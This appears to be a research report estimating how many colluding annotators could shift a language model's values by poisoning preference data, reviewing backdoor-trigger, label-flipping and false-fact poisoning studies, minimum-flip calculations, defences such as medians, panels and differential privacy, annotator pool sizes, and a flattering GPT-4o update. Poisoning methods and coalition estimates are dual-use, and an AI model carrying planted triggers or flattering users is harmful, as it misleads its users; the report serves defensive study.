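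The early experiments can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more, because they usually kept the size of the dataset fixed, so both rose together. Rando and Tramèr found weak evidence that the share matters more. Training with 3% poison for two passes exposed their model to poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130 times for 5% poison and one pass, yet the attack was weaker at 3%. But a model probably learns less from the same example twice than from two different examples.

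In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. They added poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

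Annotators have little to do with training from scratch, because the text comes largely from the web. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Outside contractors often supply the data for this stage. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

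All of these examples were texts for the model to imitate, not preference comparisons. The nearest equivalent with human feedback is *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a user who can only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one experiment, this user tried to plant false financial news in Zephyr, a 7B model. The model chose the false claim in 34% of multiple-choice questions without any poisoned ratings, and in 73% with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned ratings, and adding honest ones barely reduced it.

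Hillel and colleagues suggest that this happens because the dishonest ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ones are about other things and don't counteract them. The same explanation would fit a trigger. No honest annotator uses the secret word, so everything the model learns about it comes from the attacker.

Common questions of value are different. In the family duty example, the coalition has to outweigh honest annotators labelling the same subject, so the number of flips it needs grows in proportion to the dataset, as in the toy case. On a question that honest annotators almost never see, such as a dispute within a small religious community, the coalition would have little to outweigh, and the number of flips it needs might stay roughly fixed as the dataset grows. This is an inference from the experiments with triggers and false facts, and nobody seems to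 have tested it on value-laden questions.

Further training on honest data can also weaken a planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9B model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the behaviour slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, in a way they could not explain. Annotators who colluded early in training might therefore lose some of their influence by the end.

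### What a few hundred ratings can and can't do

*LLM Hypnosis* gives the attacker unusually little power, so it is a useful guide to annotators who can only judge responses. In the main experiments, the attacker, a simulated user, supplied 200 of the 2,000 ratings. One aim was to make Zephyr treat an invented animal, the wag, as real. When the model had to choose between a false description of the wag and a statement that there is no such animal, it chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

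But when the experimenters asked what a wag was, the model mostly answered as it had before, even with 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of open answers. The planted belief affected the model's choice between two options much more than its open answers, which are closer to how people usually use chatbots.

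The false claim appeared far more often when the attacker also wrote the answers, reaching 93% of open answers with the same 10% of the data. A coalition of annotators who only compare answers may therefore need to be many times larger than one whose members also write them.

An insecure programming shortcut did carry over to open answers. After 200 dishonest ratings, the model used it in 60% of its solutions to coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues think that it is easier to promote a habit the model already has than to teach it something that contradicts what it knows. If they are right, many values may be more like the shortcut than the wag. A language model has been trained on many arguments both for staying near one's parents and for taking the job abroad, and colluders would only need to make it more likely to produce one kind.

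These numbers may not hold for a deployed chatbot. A single user's share of the ratings would normally be far below the 10% in the main runs. The honest feedback came from a public dataset, and the experiments did not include whatever filters companies use. The training method also mattered. The main results come from a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the experimenters switched to DPO, the figures were only about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open answers. The experimenters describe the two methods as comparable, but the difference would matter to an attacker.

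### How strong is the evidence on values?

The following table sorts the doses that changed a finished language model by the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Study | Model | Poison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, harmful answers | Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | about 5% of comparisons | trigger works on most topics |
| Hidden trigger, harmful answers | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.5%, chosen | harm rated 3.4 out of 5 after five passes |
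| Hidden trigger, chosen subject | Fu and colleagues | 21 models | 3% of comparisons | mentions up by under 1 to 82 points |
| Hidden trigger, gibberish | Souly and colleagues | 600M to 13B | 250 documents | works at every size |
| Planted fact | Hillel and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | 200 of 2,000 ratings | 5% to 51–65%, multiple choice only |
| Planted opinion | Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B | 1% or 4.6%, with new answers | 18 of 24 attempts succeed |
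| General change of style | Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 5%, chosen | longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| General rise in harmful answers | Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 25%, chosen | as bad as 50% random flips |

There is almost no direct evidence on how dishonest annotators shift a model's values, because none of these studies tested a model on moral or political questions before and after corrupting some of its preference comparisons. *Best-of-Venom* comes nearest in subject, since an opinion of refugees or Planned Parenthood is a matter of values. But it measured how often the model volunteered the opinion, and did not test whether the model had changed its position on related questions, such as how many refugees a country should admit.

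The last row of the table is the closest to this report's question, because the attack changes the model broadly, without a trigger or new answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping a well-chosen 25% of the labels made Mistral 7B about as harmful as flipping a random 50% did. Since flipping a random 50% makes the labels random, the attack had in effect erased everything the comparisons taught about harmlessness. It took roughly 10,600 flips, 50 times as many as their smallest successful attack with a trigger.

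Shifting a model's views on a narrower subject might take a far smaller share of the labels. Every comparison in the dataset was about harmlessness, so the attack had to overcome all of them. If only 5% of a company's comparisons concerned family duty, and flipping a quarter of those were enough to shift the model's answers on it, the coalition would need about 1.25% of all labels. This rough estimate assumes that labels on other subjects don't affect the model's views about family. The quarter also comes from an experiment on harm, where honest annotators probably agree more than they do about family, and where the attackers could inspect a clean model before choosing which labels to flip.

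Judging by the experiments, 1–5% of the labels might be enough to change a model's behavior on a narrow topic, but a broad change in its values would probably take considerably more. Nearly all the evidence comes from models of 14B parameters or fewer, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026. The experiments don't consistently show that larger models are safer. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B models. Wu's 2B reward model tolerated more random errors than the 86M one, but the two also had different designs.

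The clearest example of feedback changing a deployed model involved no colluders. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. It acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests before release, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

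A model's tendency to agree with users is partly a matter of style, but it also affects what the model will endorse. As far as anyone knows, the users who clicked thumbs-up honestly reported what they liked. They had the effect of a very large coalition because many of them shared a taste and OpenAI gave their ratings more weight. The added weight would also have increased the influence of any group rating answers dishonestly. OpenAI did not publish the number of ratings or their weight, so outsiders can't work out how much feedback it took to change the model.

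## What can be proved about the smallest group, and about making it larger?

Experiments give only an upper bound on the minimum coalition size, so showing that a smaller group could never succeed takes a proof. The existing proofs cover models much simpler than a chatbot, and most count labels or consider one dishonest person at a time. They still help explain what keeps the minimum small and which precautions would raise it.

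### The fewest labels to flip

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or answers. They ask how few flips would turn the company's reward model into one the annotator has chosen. Their main results concern a simple kind of reward model, in which a language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights.

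When such a model is fitted by the Bradley–Terry method, the weights depend on the labels only through one total for each feature. That total is the difference in the feature between answers A and B, added up over every comparison labelled A. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model.

Suppose there is a single feature, which measures how strongly an answer puts family first. Of 100 comparisons between a family-first answer, A, and a career-first answer, B, 20 are stark, with a difference of 1 on this feature, and 80 are mild, with a difference of 0.25. Honest annotators choose A in 15 of the stark comparisons and 48 of the mild ones. This gives A a total of 15 + 48 × 0.25 = 27 out of a possible 40, so the reward model favours family. Flipping 32 of the mild labels from A to B lowers the total to 19, just under half, so the model slightly favours career.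 Flipping eight of the stark labels has the same effect.

To find the cheapest flips in general, let θ_O be the list of honest labels (1 for A and 0 for B) and θ_A the labels in any attack that achieves the goal. Let ζ be the list of changes the annotator makes, and Φ the table of feature differences, with a row for each feature and a column for each comparison. The problem is then to

minimise the sum of |ζ_i|, subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and 0 ≤ θ_O + ζ ≤ 1

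The changes must move every feature's total by as much as the original attack did, and every label must stay between 0 and 1. This is a linear programme, which ordinary software can solve without trying every combination of flips. With other measures of the size of the changes, the problem is still convex, so a search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The solution may contain fractional labels, which Kusaka and colleagues then round to 0 or 1.

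They also prove a lower bound. Of all the changes with the required effect on the totals, let v be the one with the smallest sum of squares. Then

fewest flips ≥ (sum of v_i²) / (largest |v_i|)

In the example, v is 0.32 for each stark comparison and 0.08 for each mild one. The bound is 2.56/0.32 = 8, so seven flips could not produce the same reward model.

The upper bound is the size of the smaller of two attacks, either the original or a blend of the original with v that keeps every label between 0 and 1. If the original attack only flips labels, the blend is usually identical to it, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a smaller attack exists. On artificial data, though, the true minimum was often well below the size of the original attack, and it lay between the lower bound and the size of v, which was three or four times the lower bound.

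Attackers have more room to reduce the number of labels they flip when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features. They have to match one total per feature but can choose among all the labels, so many different sets of flips will work. Adding features to the model can't reduce the number of flips needed and may increase it. On the artificial data, attackers could manage with fewer flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

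Kusaka and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of flips in Wang and colleagues' attack, which flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. On an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, they cut the flips by 20–30%, depending on the model. They cut them by 8–13% on a safety dataset of 73,907 comparisons and not at all on one of 3,820. After they set aside a fifth of that last dataset for testing, it had fewer comparisons than even the smallest model had features.

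At best, then, 5% fell to about 3.5%, and part of that reduction came with a weaker effect. On the Anthropic dataset, the original attack made Llama 2 7B's answers 108% longer than the clean model's, and the smaller attack made them 87% longer. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 55% and 27%. On the safety dataset, the smaller attack worked about as well as the original, or better.

In these experiments, training adjusted the whole network, including the features, a case the main theorems don't cover. In the worst case, an attacker would then have to match only one total, which could make the attack far easier. Kusaka and colleagues consider this estimate too pessimistic because training could settle on a different reward model that fits the same labels.

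Annotators who also write answers can add comparisons as well as flip labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on how many added comparisons it takes to produce a target model. When training includes the penalty β, the number depends on β and on how far the target is from the starting model. Their results suggest that when the target is far away, DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point than RLHF does.

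### From flips to people

Colluders can flip labels only on comparisons they judged themselves. Counting people therefore requires one more condition in the linear programme, that ζ_i = 0 for every comparison that no coalition member labelled. If several people label the same comparison, the coalition can change only its own members' labels. The minimum coalition size is then the size of the smallest group for which the programme still has a solution.

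Suppose that 20 annotators each judged one stark comparison and four mild ones. The attack with the fewest flips would change eight stark labels, which would take eight people because each has only one. But an annotator who chose A all five times can lower the total by 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 by flipping every label. Four such annotators, half as many people, could therefore produce the same reward model with 20 flips. Finding the smallest group is also harder than finding the fewest flips, because it requires comparing groups as well as labels.

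Dividing the fewest flips needed by the most labels any one person supplied gives a quick lower bound on the number of people. In the example, the bound is 8/5, so at least two people are needed, while the true minimum is four. On the Anthropic dataset, the smallest attack Kusaka and colleagues found needed about 5,600 flips. If that were the true minimum, and nobody had supplied more than 500 labels, the coalition would need at least twelve members.

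That figure would apply only to colluders who wanted to reproduce one particular reward model. Many reward models could produce the same value shift, and some may require far fewer colluders. A proven minimum for the value shift would have to hold for all of them, and nobody seems to have calculated one.

### Rules that give no one a reason to lie

A company could also try to combine annotators' judgments with a strategyproof method, meaning one where no single person can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

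Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that some existing methods fail this test. In one of their examples, two annotators care about different features, which we can call warmth and accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on warmth and zero on accuracy. The company estimates each annotator's reward function and adds the two together, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.75. If the annotator who likes warmth pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises that annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to zero.

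With more annotators, a single liar can do far more damage. In the worst case, everyone else mildly prefers option A, and the liar claims to care intensely about something that only option B offers and nobody really values. The model can then be almost worthless to the group, however many honest members it has. This depends on a method that estimates how strongly each person feels and so lets one intense preference outweigh many mild ones. In ordinary pooled training, an annotator who supplies 1% of the labels can't get more weight by exaggerating.

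However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, which is 5% for 20 annotators. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory. When there are three or more options, the theorem implies that a strategyproof rule without randomness must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options. If the rule always follows one voter, and that voter's first choice is everyone else's last while that voter's second choice is everyone else's first, the rule satisfies one person instead of nearly satisfying all k.

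To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can have any combination of features, so that its warmth, for example, can change without affecting its accuracy. Their method estimates each annotator's weight for every feature, takes the median across annotators, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. Under this assumption, the best model depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating.

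Because the weights are estimates, the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a liar can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per person, so four times as many labels would halve the maximum gain. This maximum is larger if the liar's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly.

The loss to the group from using this method is roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants that the theorem does not specify. The second term grows with the number of annotators, k. With ten features (d) and 100 annotators, each person would need to supply about 100,000 labels (n) to bring this term down to 1. Annotators rarely produce nearly that many, so the guarantee may mean little in practice for a large pool.

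*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result by assuming that the company already knows everyone's preferences, and that each question put to the model is a separate choice between two answers. It analyses two strategyproof methods, under which an annotator choosing between two answers can't gain by voting for the one they like less. In voting by issues, annotators' votes settle each question separately, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. In a random dictatorship, the company picks an annotator at random for each question and follows their choice.

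In the worst case, random dictatorship also gives the group an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible benefit, because a few people may care intensely about a question on which nearly everyone else mildly prefers the other answer. This does not seem to happen often. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, runaway trolleys and chatbot answers, and found only limited losses.

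Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary pooled training is itself strategyproof if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model will face in use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which pooled training instead acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, and annotators can gain by misreporting. The results differ because their assumptions differ, and real annotators probably don't fully meet the first set, since people are often inconsistent.

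### Why protection against one liar isn't enough

A strategyproof method can still be manipulated by two people working together. Suppose three annotators decide two questions by majority vote. Ana strongly wants a yes on the first question and slightly prefers a no on the second. Ben strongly wants a yes on the second and slightly prefers a no on the first. Carla prefers a no on both. If they vote honestly, the answer to both questions is no. Neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying alone, but if they agree to vote yes on both, each wins the question they care about most and loses only a little on the other. The same deal would benefit them under random dictatorship.

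Strategyproofness is no defence against bribery, even of one annotator. The theorems assume that annotators want the model that suits them best, but an annotator who takes a bribe wants whatever the briber is paying for.

In voting theory, when n voters have random preferences, a coalition's power depends on how its size compares with √n. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, show that a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly as its size grows around √n, so there is no exact size at which it suddenly becomes powerful.

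Xia gives a broader classification for n voters who choose independently, each according to the same probability distribution. As n grows, the number of voters needed to change an outcome is almost always zero, of the order of √n, or of the order of n, unless no number is enough.

### Medians and panels

Statisticians often replace a mean with a median to limit the influence of extreme values. Suppose 21 annotators rate how strongly a model should favour family over career, from 0 to 100, and their honest ratings are 40, 42, 44 and so on up to 80. The annotators with the highest ratings then agree to give zero instead.

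| Colluders | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 56.2 | 58 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 54 |
| 5 | 41.9 | 50 |
| 10 | 26.2 | 40 |
| 11 | 23.3 | 0 |

It takes three colluders to lower the mean rating by ten points and five to lower the median that much. The median would be much harder to shift if honest annotators nearly agreed. If all their ratings were between 59 and 61, even ten colluders could lower the median by only one point.

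The median does worse when opinion is divided into two camps. If eleven people say 80 and ten say 20, one person switching sides moves the median from 80 to 20 but lowers the mean by less than three points. Many questions of value divide people like this, so using a median could reduce the size of the smallest coalition able to shift the result.

For a choice between two answers, the equivalent of a median is a majority vote. Suppose a company sends each comparison to three annotators, chosen at random, and trains on the majority's choice. If 5% of the pool are colluders, they are the majority on only 0.7% of comparisons. To be the majority on 5% of comparisons, they would have to make up about 13.5% of the pool, or about 19% with panels of five.

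This arithmetic makes panels look more secure than they are, because it assumes that honest annotators always outvote a lone colluder. If each honest annotator is instead right 75% of the time, a panel of three without colluders picks the wrong answer on about 16% of comparisons. With one colluder who always votes for the wrong answer, this rises to 44%, because the colluder wins unless both of the others are right.

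If 5% of the pool are colluders, they raise the share of wrong results from 15.6% to 20.0% with panels of three, and from 25% to 28.8% with one annotator per comparison. Panels therefore reduce the total number of errors but slightly increase the number that colluders cause. Against a small coalition, panels of three reduce the number that colluders cause only when honest annotators are right more than about 79% of the time.

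If honest annotators are split 60 to 40 on family duty, and colluders recruited at random always vote for the minority answer, the colluders must make up a sixth of the pool to produce a tie. This is true for single annotators and for panels of any odd size. But panels of three need three times as many labels. The coalition must also triple if the company hires three times as many people to supply them, but it can stay the same size if the company gives the same people more work.

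These calculations also depend on chance deciding who judges what. Anyone who controls task assignment could put colluders on the same panel.

### Limits on each person's influence

Capping the number of labels per person raises the minimum coalition size more directly. If shifting the model's values takes 1% of the labels and nobody may supply more than 0.1%, the coalition needs at least ten members.

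A cap on each person's total work can still leave one topic exposed. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 comparisons, 500 concern family duty, and flipping 116 of those reverses the preference. With a cap of 100 labels per person, two people might be enough if all their work happened to be on that topic. If the company also allowed each person only five labels on family duty, reversing the preference would take at least 24 people. To enforce the topic limit, the company would have to sort comparisons by topic before handing them out and prevent people from opening several accounts.

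*Limits on each score.* *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies systems in which people score many items and most items receive few scores. It requires a method for combining scores in which removing any one voter changes no item's combined score by more than a chosen amount, L. A group of F dishonest voters can then move a combined score by at most F × L, so moving it by x takes at least x/L people.

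Neither the mean nor the ordinary median meets this requirement. If a dishonest voter is the only person to score an item, the median is whatever that voter says. Allouah and colleagues therefore use a median with a pull towards zero, which is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − each voter's score|

With L at 0.5, one voter who scores an item 100 moves it from 0 to 0.5, and three such voters move it to 1.5. With enough voters, the pull toward 0 hardly matters. There is also a version of the mean with the same protection, which matches the ordinary mean once there are enough voters. If L is 0.5 and all scores are between −10 and 10, 160 voters are enough.

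*Privacy as a defence.* Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, offers something close to a proven minimum coalition size. A private training method adds random noise, so that changing one item of data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, point out that this also limits poisoning. Changing k items can multiply a probability by at most e^(kε), so making an outcome τ times as likely takes

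k ≥ (1/ε) × ln τ

changed items. To count people instead, the privacy guarantee has to cover everything one person contributes. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define such a guarantee for all of an annotator's labels. Suppose that honest training has a 1% chance of producing a model with some unwanted leaning, and that colluders want to raise this to 10%. With ε at 0.1, there would have to be at least 24 of them, whatever they knew and whichever labels they changed. With ε at 1, three might be enough.

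The noise makes the reward model less accurate. Flipping some labels at random is a simple way to get privacy, but protecting all of a person's labels takes many flips. With ε at 1 and 500 labels per person, each label would stay correct with a probability of only 50.05%. Zhang and colleagues do better by averaging each person's labels into one contribution, removing outliers and adding noise to the result. Their guarantee also allows a small extra probability of failure, which weakens the bound on coalition size somewhat. But when Ma and colleagues attacked some simple private learning methods, they did less damage than the theorem allows, so the true minimum may be higher than the bound.

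Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every token of the answer. A changed example can affect only one model, so if the winning token leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k examples can't alter it, even if each change completely controls one model's vote. Assuming complete control is very cautious, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the worst case more precisely by using information about the networks' internal workings.

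Ghitu and Wicker split an Anthropic preference dataset into 20 parts and trained three small models with DPO. With one changed example, the first token of the answer was guaranteed to stay the same on 86–95% of test prompts, depending on the model. With nine changed examples, this fell to 10–46% under a simple voting system and 42–62% under one with a run-off. The guarantees covered only the start of an answer, about six tokens for one changed example under the simpler system.

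The method did much better against a real attack than its guarantees imply. Ghitu and Wicker used Fu and colleagues' attack to poison 10% of the comparisons so that a model would mention Tesla. In the most vulnerable case, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 6%.

This guarantee is for a number of changed examples, not annotators. An annotator with 500 labels could have some in all 20 parts, so protection against nine changed examples may not protect against even one person. If a company put all of each annotator's labels in the same part, the guarantee would apply to a number of annotators instead. Twenty models could then protect against at most nine colluders, and protecting against 50 would take at least 101 models, all of which would have to run for every answer. In another experiment with 500 models, an answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of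 0.3.

### Training methods for unreliable labels

Developers could also keep their usual data and change how they train on it. *PORT* (2026) reviews several versions of DPO for noisy labels. Some give less weight to labels that may be wrong, others use an existing reward model to discard doubtful comparisons, and others limit the influence of outliers.

Many of these methods assume that errors are random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one, Robust DPO, which assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being flipped (this ε has nothing to do with privacy). If a share p of the labels favours A, the method in effect estimates the true share as

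(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 10%. In the earlier toy case, where 60 of 100 labels favour A, the estimate is 62.5%, and the gap in reward rises from 0.41 to 0.51. This is a sensible correction for random errors, which shrink gaps. But if colluders flip eleven labels, leaving 49 for A, the estimate is 48.75%, which slightly increases B's small lead. Because the correction always leaves the same answer ahead, it cannot restore the honest result.

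*TPO* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which experimenters swap 10–40% of the labels either at random or according to the margin between the two answers. Swapping by margin is closer to what colluders might do. But to test protection against a coalition, researchers would also have to assign the swaps to particular annotators.

*RE-PO* (2025) uses annotators' identities to estimate how reliable each one is, and gives unreliable annotators less weight. On a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised Llama 3 8B's score on a general test of answer quality from 36.7 to 41.1, and Mistral 7B's from 28.8 to 31.8. These gains suggest that the weights reflect real differences between annotators. However, the experiment did not include colluders, who might raise their own reliability scores by agreeing with one another.

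### The cost to honest minorities

Most of these defences reduce the influence of people who disagree with the rest, so they affect honest dissenters as well as colluders. If eleven annotators give a rating of 80 and ten give 20, the median is 80, and it would stay at 80 if the ten changed their ratings to 0 or 70. The mean, about 51, reflects both groups.

Panels have a similar effect. If 10% of annotators hold an opinion and always vote for it, it wins 10% of comparisons with single annotators but only 2.8% with panels of three. Under Allouah and colleagues' method with L at 0.5, three honest people who give an item a score of 10 can raise its overall score only to 1.5, the same as three liars could. If only a few annotators know a particular language or religious tradition, this would limit their influence on the questions they understand best.

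Removing outliers can be worse, because a company may discard a minority's labels without realising they formed a pattern. Reliability weights carry the same risk.

A company could instead set a minimum level of benefit that the model must provide to everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Pooled training, random dictatorship and maximising total benefit each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen its answers at random. A minimum level protected them but lowered the average benefit, mostly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people greatly reduced the benefit to others.

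The minimum works by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. That could help a coalition, since its members might get extra weight by exaggerating how badly the model serves them. The proofs that voting by issues and random dictatorship are strategyproof don't cover this method, so a company that used it would need a way to check such claims.

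## How many people label the data, and what coalition size does that imply?

The number of colluding annotators an attack needs depends on how many labels it requires, how many annotators supplied the data, and how evenly they shared the work. The last two are public for only a few annotator pools, most of them old or built for research.

### The first pools were tiny

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Its reward model learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. If the contractors shared the ranking equally, each supplied about 2.5% of the data.

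Anthropic relied on even fewer people at first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company invited workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with a model and choose between two answers at each turn. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data.

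Anthropic later sent its most important tasks to about 30 "select" workers. Half came from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid by the task, and half from Upwork, a freelancing site where it could pay by the hour. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk half supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons. The average Mechanical Turk worker therefore supplied about 5.5% of the week's comparisons, and the average Upwork worker about 1.2%.

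Anthropic mostly let these few workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and it checked how well they wrote, not which answers they chose. When its researchers judged some of the same pairs of answers, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. With so much honest disagreement, a few deliberately false labels would have been hard to spot.

A larger group did the red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 US workers held 38,961 red-teaming conversations. At each turn, they marked the more harmful of two answers. About 50 of the workers supplied about 80% of the conversations, so the busiest 32 must have supplied more than half.

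A few workers earned more per hour by reusing a template that produced insults, changing only one or two words each time. Because some of their work was repetitive, their share of the labels probably overstates their influence on the model. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the busiest workers had distorted their main results, which compared how vulnerable different models were to attack, and found no significant effect. They didn't test whether a reward model trained without those workers would have turned out differently.

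### Research datasets with hundreds or thousands of people

Later research datasets spread the work more widely, sometimes because their creators wanted a broader range of opinion. One example is MultiPref, which Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used in *ResponseRank* to test a new way of training reward models. Its 227 annotators compared 10,461 pairs of answers. Four people judged each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in a relevant subject. This makes about 41,800 judgments, or 184 per person on average.

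HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, has 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for a total of 36,000 to 60,000 judgments. At MultiPref's average workload, that would take about 200 to 330 people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, presents Community Alignment, the largest open dataset of this kind. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose the best of four answers each time. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and the average was 65. A few very busy people would usually raise the average well above the median, so the work was probably spread fairly evenly.

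The same is true of PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators and 27,172 comparisons. Its median was 19 and its average 18.

Headcounts for older datasets aren't always reliable. The Community Alignment paper lists 115 annotators for Anthropic's 2022 data, but Ganguli and colleagues counted 324 for the red-teaming alone. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since 115 is how many red-team workers filled in a survey about their backgrounds.

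### What is known about today's laboratories

The best figures for the models people use in 2026 come from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Internal documents show them training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, citing another internal document. It is unclear whether this figure refers to a single project or several combined. Some of these contractors check their colleagues' work instead of rating answers, so the number who supply preference comparisons could be much lower.

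| Pool | Date | People | Labels | How the work was shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | about 40 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | unknown |
| Anthropic's first assistant | 2022 | about 20 busy workers, later about 30 "select" ones, plus others | about 162,000 comparisons | 20 people supplied about 80% early on |
| Anthropic's red team | 2022 | 324 | 38,961 conversations | 50 people supplied about 80% |
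| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | median of 19 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | unknown | 36,000–60,000 judgments | unknown |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 227 | about 41,800 judgments | average of 184 |
| Community Alignment | 2026 | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | median of 67 |
| OpenAI, Project Lily | 2026 | hundreds | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI, various projects | 2026 | more than 10,000 | unknown | unknown |

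Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many annotators compare answers for its current models, how many comparisons they supply, or how much of the work the busiest annotators do. It is also unclear who judges questions about religion or politics. Any estimate of coalition size for a current model therefore depends on an assumed pool of annotators.

### From a share of labels to a number of people

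If everyone in a group supplies the same share of the labels, the conversion is simple:

people needed = share of labels needed / share each person supplies, rounded up

This assumes that colluders use all of their labels for the attack and that the company keeps them all.

Anthropic's early harmlessness data, which Rando and Tramèr used for their hidden-trigger experiments, is the best case for estimating coalition size. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons corrupted the reward model, but changing the finished language model took about 5%. Anthropic's workers both wrote the prompts and judged the answers, as the attack requires.

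The dataset has about 42,000 comparisons. If 20 people supplied 80% of them in equal shares, each supplied 1,680, or 4% of the total. Two people could then reach the 5% needed to change the language model. Corrupting the reward model would take about 210 labels, an eighth of one person's work. If the 20 people did not share the work equally, the busiest of them supplied more than 4% and might have reached 5% alone.

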